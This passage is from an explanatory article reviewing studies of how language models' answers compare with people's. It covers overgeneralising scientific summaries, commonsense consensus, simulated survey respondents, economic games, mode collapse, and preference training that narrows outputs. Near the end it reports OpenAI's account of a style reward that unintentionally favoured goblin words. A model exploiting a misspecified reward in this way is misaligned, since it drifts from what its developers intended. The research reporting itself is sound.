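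Fascendini and colleagues report that the models in the riddle test answered without written reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* found that prompts asking for careful thought reliably improved results on altered puzzles but didn't close the gap. Reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar version of a puzzle. In the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, a pair of rabbits keeps breeding. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without written reasoning correctly concluded that their number would stay the same, but a reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and returned to the usual sequence.

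The newest models in the riddle test differed considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly treated most of the altered riddles as literal questions and had the highest overall score, 91%. Every other model treated more than a third of them as trick questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be partly due to hidden reasoning, which was also possible in the tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy, so recent models can still have this weakness.

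### Summaries that claim too much

Simplification also occurs when the model has the full text in front of it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of research from leading journals. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary could make a finding broader than the original did:

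- It could drop the limits on who or what the finding covered, turning a result about the patients in a trial into one about patients in general.
- It could change the past tense to the present, so that "did not result in" became "does not increase".
- It could turn a finding into a recommendation.

One original text reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The study compared two doses with a placebo over a fixed period, but the summary answers the simpler question of whether the drug works.

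The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the models' summaries of them.

| | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

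Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models they tested this way, and they don't know why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, however.

For a human comparison, they used 100 full medical articles that experts had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, that ratio would put the models at about 68%, which is a little over twice as often, not 4.85 times.

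The study compared the models with specialists writing for other specialists, not with ordinary readers. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research in which scientists and science reporters also often overstated findings, so the models may have learned the error partly from people. But the size of the error varied greatly between models, although all of them learned from large collections of human writing. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, so learning from human text doesn't make the error inevitable. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may contribute, because raters may reward answers that sound confident and widely useful.

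The effect of temperature is also evidence that these claims are not simply the most common answer. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If overstatement had always been the most likely continuation, a lower temperature should have made it more frequent.

The measure is also strict, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted any conclusion broader than the original without judging whether the evidence supported it. Even a change from "was associated" to "is associated" counted, though many readers would hardly notice it and it may sometimes be justified.

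Most of the newer models the study tested in March 2025 overstated more than the older ones, although the ChatGPT-4.5 preview did better than most of the other new models. All ten models are now old, and they differed enough that it is risky to assume today's models overstate to the same degree.

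## How closely models' answers match people's

Researchers can test the typicality claim by putting the same questions to people and to models. Some go further and use models as simulated respondents, treating their outputs as if they were answers from a sample of people, because models are cheaper and faster to question.

A model can match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary or how groups differ. Suppose equal numbers of young and old people rate a policy from 1 to 7, and the young give it 3 on average and the old give it 5. A model that always answers 4 has the right average but no spread. Another model might have the right average and spread but give the same mix of answers whether a prompt describes a young person or an old one, so it doesn't reproduce the difference between the groups.

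### Agreeing with the majority

Tests of common sense usually have an answer key, which assumes that everyone finds the same things obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used people's actual answers instead. Its 4,407 statements ranged from plain facts ("The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church") to sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The raters were 2,046 US residents recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement had about 23 raters.

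A respondent's consensus score is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's answer. The overall score is the geometric average of the two:

commonsense score = √(consensus × awareness)

Someone who scores 90% on one measure and 40% on the other gets a combined score of 60%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 65%. Of the 21 people who rated the saying about showing up, 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which lowered its consensus score, but it correctly predicted that most people would agree.

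A model that always returned the most common answer would score 100%. The 35 models averaged 71.9%, and the best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%. Most models had similar scores for consensus and awareness, so a model that scores 82% disagrees with the majority on roughly 18% of statements.

People often disagree with the majority too, so Nguyen and colleagues compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. Mixtral-8x22B scored above 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus above only about a third. People had a slight advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority, but the results held under an alternative score designed to account for this.

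Within a model family, scores rose by about 8.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The pattern was weaker across families. For example, Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small open model, did about as well as GPT-4. A model's score also did not rise significantly with its popularity among visitors to LM Arena, so the models people prefer may not be the ones that agree with them most.

The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. Most of the exceptions were sayings, which a person can easily reject while still expecting most people to accept them. The matching answers don't establish the typicality claim. A system with no view apart from what people usually say would answer both questions alike, but so would a system that wrongly took its own judgement to be everyone's. And when a model gave the same answer to both questions, that answer was often not the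 majority's.

Nguyen and colleagues also used each model as a simulated population, reading a 70% probability of "yes" as 70% of simulated people saying yes. They scored each statement by how close the population came to unanimity and how well its members predicted the majority:

statement score = √(2 × |share agreeing − 0.5| × share predicting the majority correctly)

For the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% of people agreed and 95% expected others to, for a score of 83%. In GPT-3.5's simulated population, 95% agreed but only 40% expected others to, for a score of 60%.

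Across all the statements, the best models' scores had a correlation of up to 0.43 with people's, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of only 0.13. When the researchers split the human sample at random into two halves, the halves' scores had a correlation of 0.60. Comparing these figures understates the gap between models and people. Each half contains only 11 or 12 ratings of a typical statement, so chance lowers the human figure, whereas the models were compared with the full sample, whose scores are less noisy. By a standard correction for sample size, a model whose scores matched people's true scores would have a correlation of roughly 0.87 with the full sample's.

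GPT-5 was among these models, but most date from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Llama 2 and 3. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's models, though they are good evidence that learning from the web does not by itself make a model agree with the majority.

### Predicting a stranger's choice

A newer study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It asked people and GPT-5.4 to read pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. The team wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 couldn't have memorized the survey's results, because it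 made its choices before they were public.

The table shows how well different choices predict one person's choice between the same two stories. The model's agreement rates follow from the correlations because each story in a pair was about equally likely to win.

| Predictor | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
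| GPT-5.4, after written reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice about four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4's choice predicts a person's choice better than another randomly selected person's choice does, but not better than the first person's own choice on another occasion. The study doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would predict it better than a majority vote of several people.

Simple arithmetic explains how a typical answer can do this. Suppose a share p of people, more than half, prefer story A. Someone who always says A agrees with a random person with probability p. Two random people agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

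P(two people agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

When a question has two possible answers, let p be the share of people who give the more common, or typical, answer. If p is 80%, the typical answer matches a random person's answer 80% of the time, but two random people match only 68% of the time. The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive whenever people disagree but lean one way.

This doesn't make the typical respondent similar to anyone in particular, since hardly anyone sides with the majority on every question in a long list of unrelated ones. Similarly, the centre of a ring isn't on the ring, even though it is closer to each point on the ring than most of those points are to one another.

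The model also benefits from being more consistent than people. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people chose as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 answering directly and 6% after reasoning. They also estimate that, apart from this noise, about 80% of people prefer the same story in an average pair, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% after reasoning. The standard errors are large, at about 12 percentage points.

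With noise included, these estimates imply that an average person picks the majority's preferred story about 71% of the time, and GPT-5.4 does so 83% or 89% of the time. GPT-5.4 is therefore more conventional than the average person here, whereas most models in the common-sense test were less conventional. The two studies used different questions and methods, so we can't attribute the difference to newer models alone.

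GPT-5.4 also came close to people's average valuations. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated how much income each basic story was worth to people and to the model. When the model answered directly, its valuations rose one for one with people's. However, the order of the stories affected the model's answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. So the model can match people's average valuations even though it answers surveys differently.

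The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like risk and altruism. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. The model's success came from predicting Americans' typical preferences rather than the differences between individuals.

### Games with other players

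Economic games test behaviour for which there may be no typical written answer to copy. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, asking for 19 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 20, asking for 18 earns it if the other asks for 19, and so on. A player's request therefore suggests how many steps ahead they have thought.

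Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The 108 people in the original experiment typically asked for 17. Every model except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, and GPT-3.5's requests varied more than people's. Changing the language of the instructions, or telling the model to act as a human or a rational player, could change the results considerably. Of the methods they tried, only fine-tuning GPT-4o on human results reproduced the human pattern, and Gao and colleagues believe the model was merely copying the data from the original experiment.

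In a more famous game, the beauty contest, models appear to reason further ahead than people. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who all expected one another to be rational would choose 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites research in which people guessed about 37 on average and leading models about 18. Familiarity may explain some of the contrast, since the models Gao and colleagues tested could recite the rules of the classic games but not those of the 11–20 game.

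Models also differ from one another far more than we would expect if they all imitated the same average person. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, and according to Teo, their cooperation rates varied 48-fold. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models tend to share money more fairly and cooperate more often than people, but also play closer to game theory's predictions in beauty-contest games. This behavior doesn't match that of an average person or a purely selfish player.

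Raising a language model's temperature can make its answers more varied, but it may not reproduce the behaviour that makes people's answers vary. Teo had versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 play a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot. People usually contribute about half their money at first and less as the game goes on. Raising the temperature made the models' first contributions more varied, but at every model size, contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds. The largest model had 32 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

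Models that reason in writing can also be further from people in how they play games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people follow game theory less as games become more complex, with a correlation of −0.44 between complexity and following the theory. The correlation was almost the same for models without special training in reasoning (−0.40 to −0.42), but only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because it followed the theory nearly all the time. Play that is stronger in theory doesn't always beat people, however. *Not Yet* (2026) found that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields, partly because thinking too many steps ahead was a disadvantage.

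An early, much-cited comparison appeared to show a closer match. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots personality tests and economic games. The Santa Fe Institute, summarizing the version published in 2024, reported that GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from humans. Jared Wadley wrote in a University of Michigan article that ChatGPT was more altruistic and cooperative than the average person, and that its personalities and preferences were much narrower than people's. These findings are compatible because the choices of a model that always contributes half of its money could each pass for a person's, even though a thousand people's choices would vary.

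### The average human fallacy

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it the "average human fallacy" to assume that a model behaves like an average person. It is one of six fallacies he finds in proposals to replace research participants with models. The others are:

- treating the prediction of text as human intelligence;
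- taking a match between answers as evidence that people and models arrive at them in the same way;
- attributing beliefs and feelings to models;
- treating labels such as "Black woman" as if everyone they describe thought alike;
- using models as a primary source of evidence about the human mind.

Lin argues that developers want models to be more accurate and helpful than the average person, while psychologists often study the mistakes and biases that developers try to remove. The training text also overrepresents some people. Even a model trained on representative text might not reflect the text's writers, because post-training can change the model's answers.

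For example, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave GPT-5 the same personality questionnaire 20 times. The figures are average scores out of 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 (0.18) | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Extraversion | 3.10 (0.37) | 3.18 (0.90) |
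| Neuroticism | 2.11 (0.21) | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5's average score is close to people's on extraversion but not on the other three traits, and its scores vary much less than people's on all four. Its answers fit a calm, diligent and agreeable assistant, which is what developers aim for in post-training. A questionnaire doesn't show whether the model would behave that way in practice.

Lin's strongest practical objection is that nobody can know in advance whether a model's answers will match people's, so researchers have to question people anyway. The life-story study is partly a counterexample, since its model recovered several average preferences that nobody had published. But we know this only because Abdel Haq and colleagues also surveyed thousands of people. They present the model as a complement to human data rather than a replacement.

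### Whose average?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 opinion-poll questions. They scored the match between a model's probabilities and the answers of the whole population or one of 60 groups:

match = 1 − (average distance between the two sets of answers) / (number of options − 1)

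The distance is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose 50% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and nobody "not at all". A model that always says "a great deal" is 0.7 steps away, so it scores 0.77. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all four options scores 0.73. The first model scores only slightly higher than the second, which uses no information about people's answers, because the score also depends on how well the spread of answers matches.

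Each of the 60 groups matched the general population better than any model did. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Base models came closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, who resemble the paid raters OpenAI had described. All the models poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

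Text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, matched liberals better than very conservative people, but it matched both groups less well than the earlier base model davinci. Davinci scored 0.77 for both groups, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. It typically gave one option a probability above 99%, whereas liberals disagree among themselves. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but lacked the variety of views within those groups. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match a little, but it didn't eliminate any of the differences in how well they matched different groups.

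The people in such comparisons are often Americans. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries who had taken the World Values Survey. GPT's answers were most like those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least like those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's (a correlation of −0.70).

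The same pattern appeared in tasks that didn't ask for opinions. When GPT had to pick the two most closely related items from sets such as shampoo, hair and beard, it tended to group them by category (hair and beard) rather than by use (hair and shampoo). Its choices were most like those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to do. People in the rest of the world more often mention family and social roles.

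Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with surveys of different countries. The judgements varied by language, but they still matched WEIRD countries best and didn't reproduce the moral differences between countries.

### Simulating particular people

If a general model's answers are too uniform, a researcher can give it information about one person. A "digital twin" is a model prompted with someone's earlier answers and asked to predict their next ones. Early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins based on long interviews that predicted people's answers to a social survey 83% as accurately as those people reproduced their own earlier answers. Models given only demographic facts scored 74% on the same measure.

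*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more broadly, comparing people with their digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins were built with GPT-4.1 from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an average error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

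| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Predictions made without any information about the person were nearly as accurate as the twins'. Adding that information improved the correlation more. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but their answers are in the right order.

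In the same study, the twins' average answer to a question differed from people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error we would expect from asking only eight people. The twins' answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was still only 0.23.

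These results look much worse than the earlier ones partly because the studies calculated correlation differently. The interview study correlated each person's answers with their twin's across different questions. Almost everyone approves of honesty more than littering, so a model that gives everybody the same typical answers can do well on that measure. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and correlated answers with the twins' across different people, so giving everybody the typical answer doesn't raise the correlation.

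More recent models show the same difference between populations and individuals. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict answers in a long-running Dutch survey. Given no information about the respondents, GPT-5.4 chose the exact answer 47.8% of the time on the survey's regular questions. Given their background and most relevant earlier answers, it reached 53.1%. The match between the overall distributions of predicted and actual answers improved much more, with a measure of the distance between them falling from 0.53 to 0.31.

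Jia and colleagues also sorted the people, and separately their simulated versions, into groups with similar answers. In most tests the two groupings agreed no better than chance. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups, but highest for people with common answer patterns and lowest for people with rare ones. A survey based on these simulations could therefore get many percentages roughly right but be wrong about which opinions go together and about people with unusual opinions.

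In the newest work on personality, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that models often stay close to what is typical of the population even when they have a person's own writing. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one. Better use of the available information may still help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced people's full survey answers with summaries from a program trained to make them for one task, predicting how people would respond to product prices. With the summaries, the share of responses that a small version of GPT-5.4 predicted exactly rose from 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. The people and products in the test were new to the program, but the test doesn't show that the same summaries would work for other kinds of questions.

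## Why models' answers vary less than people's

In a presentation of *SimpleStrat*, a method for getting more varied answers from language models, a model asked to play rock-paper-scissors answered "rock" 99 times out of 100. People who write about the game also mention paper and scissors, and pretraining rewards a model for reproducing those proportions, so much of the variety probably disappeared after pretraining. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives the same one or few answers nearly every time. Homogenization is the broader term for outputs that are less varied than people's would be.

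### Sampling and standard instructions

The simplest cause is a low temperature, since near zero a model gives its most likely answer almost every time. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach 90%. In the earlier pet example, "dog" and "cat" together already reach 90%, so "parrot" never appears, even at a temperature of 1.

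Standard instructions narrow the answers in another way. A company usually places the same hidden text, called a system prompt, before every conversation. People guessing how many sweets a jar holds each draw on their own experience, but when a thousand users ask a chatbot, its answers are all conditioned on the same page of advice about being careful and helpful, followed by a few words from each user. The shared page makes the model much more likely to answer as one type of writer than as any other, so its answers resemble repeated guesses by that one type.

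Preference training goes further, because it changes the learned distribution itself.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who compare answers for preference training. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained models on chess games.) Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more familiar one, and the reward model learns to do the same. Zhang and colleagues write this as

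reward(answer) = quality(answer) + α ln p(answer)

where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the raters' liking for familiar text. They also include a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.

Preference training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β ln(new p / p) to be equal for all answers, which means that

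new p(answer) ∝ p(answer) × e^(reward(answer)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting in the reward turns part of the exponential into p^(α/β), so

new p(answer) ∝ p(answer)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(answer)/β)

Equally good answers have the same quality factor, so it cancels, and each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power. That power is greater than one whenever α is positive, and it is two if α equals β.

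Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, because a temperature of T raises them to the power 1/T. In the pet example, "dog" rises from 60% to 78%, even though the user has left the temperature at 1. If the user also lowers the temperature to 0.5, the powers multiply and "dog" reaches 94%. A temperature of 2 would exactly restore the original proportions for one-token answers, but not for longer ones, because temperature acts on each token separately.

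The algebra gives a simple power of p only if the same model supplies p in both the raters' bias and the KL penalty. Preference training usually starts from a fine-tuned model, so the result is normally that model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. This still favours familiar answers, but it isn't the same as lowering the temperature of either model.

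To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same score for correctness, but raters tended to find the more familiar one more helpful. For each standard deviation by which one answer was more probable than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 times as high by one base model's probabilities and 1.47 times as high by another's. The fitted values of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

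Those values can't be used directly in the formula for the power, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale becomes 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. If β were 0.1, the power would be 6.7 using the per-token value and 1.06 using the whole-answer value. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect but don't establish its size. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since a more probable answer may be clearer.

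In four other sets of preferences, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these sets, and another mixed human and machine judgements. These two sets are weaker evidence about human taste, though they suggest that replacing human raters with a model wouldn't remove the bias.

### Asking for several answers at once

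Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A model that always gives its most likely reply will tell the stock joke when asked for one, but even that model produces some variety when asked for a range of jokes, because the most likely reply is then a varied list.

One of their examples is a story that has to begin "Without a goodbye". In three attempts, a model wrote that a woman called Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. With the new prompt, it wrote different stories about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

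Poems, stories and jokes produced with the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on a computed measure of diversity as those produced with a direct request. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
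| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once, but the probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that the probabilities help. GPT-4o was allowed up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. It covered 92.8% of the possibilities when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt instead, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%.

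The stated probabilities can still be informative. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, whereas it kept naming California and Texas when asked directly. Asking for answers with probabilities uses more computing than asking for a single answer, and smaller models sometimes gave worse answers this way.

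### Sameness within and between models

Users who get a dull answer from one model may try another, but this helps only if the models tend to give different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and reported on 25 models in detail. They then used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and score how similar two lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

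In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models.

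Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison makes the similarity look more remarkable than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, half of the pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains after this correction.

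In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, language models wrote a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. Most answers therefore shared one comparison, and the rest were spread across many rare ones. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates how uniform models' answers usually are.

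People have also compared time to a river since ancient times. Neither study includes human answers, so neither can show that people's answers would have varied more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid participants, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Simulated people who share one mind

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compare models with people and separate two kinds of variety that look the same in a simple count of answers. Suppose half of all answers link "obligation" with red and half with blue. People may have different ideas, with half of them always saying red and the other half always saying blue, or they may all be undecided and pick one of the two at random each time.

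Researchers can tell these apart by asking each person twice. In an earlier experiment, people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, then later chose again. Murthy and colleagues gave the same words to open models with seven billion weights, simulating 150 people per model, and compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation between simulated people. On their measure of the difference, real people scored 15.8, higher than any model.

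In the second task, people and language models judged which of two things is more like a third, for instance whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. A statistical model used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a thing. For people, the estimate was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians. Most of the language models scored far lower, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

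The study compared five pairs of models, one of each pair with preference training and one without. Preference training generally reduced diversity on both tasks, though the Gemma models were a partial exception. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models without it were also less diverse than people. Nearly all of those models had already been fine-tuned on example answers, so the study provides little evidence about base models. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI rather than human raters. The models are also small and old.

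### How much of the blandness is a product choice

Lin blames blandness on product choices, including training, so evidence that preference training narrows answers doesn't refute him. But users can't retrain the model, and the results of the studies above are mixed on whether they can get the variety back by changing the sampling and the prompt.

Raising the temperature alone recovers little variety. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, and 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity score above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity, so min-p's failure doesn't rule out other methods. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* describes a sampling method that keeps drawing conceptually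 distinct results from existing models, which suggests that ordinary sampling leaves much of the learned variety unused.

In Murthy and colleagues' colour task, raising the temperature also increased diversity less than changing the prompt did. This makes sense, because a higher temperature makes each simulated person less consistent without giving any of them a settled view of their own. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more than describing each person's age, home town and job, but still not to the human level.

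Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best measure of how much diversity a prompt can recover. They followed one family of models, Tulu 3, through its training and scored the diversity of the models' poems from 0% to 100%.

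| Stage | Direct request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | – |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 20.8% | about 30% |
| After preference training | 10.8% | about 30% |

The better prompt recovered a little over half of the variety that training had removed. At least with this prompt, the remaining loss isn't due to how people use the finished model.

These figures also weaken the claim that raters' taste is the main cause. Fine-tuning on example answers accounts for about 25 of the 35 points lost, and no rater compares answers at that stage. Part of that loss may be harmless, since a base model can score as diverse by giving off-topic answers. Still, learning to answer in the style of a limited set of examples seems to make a model's answers considerably less varied before preference training begins.

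### Favourites that no crowd chose

These effects could still leave a model giving people's favourite answer, only too often, but a reward can also promote an answer that hardly anyone would give. Suppose a base model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a goblin 0.1% of the time. If the reward for goblins is higher by 7β, the formula for preference training multiplies their odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, which makes the goblin more likely than the river.

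OpenAI described a case like this in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

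OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words, which nobody had intended. OpenAI also argues that a trend on the internet would have spread more evenly across users.

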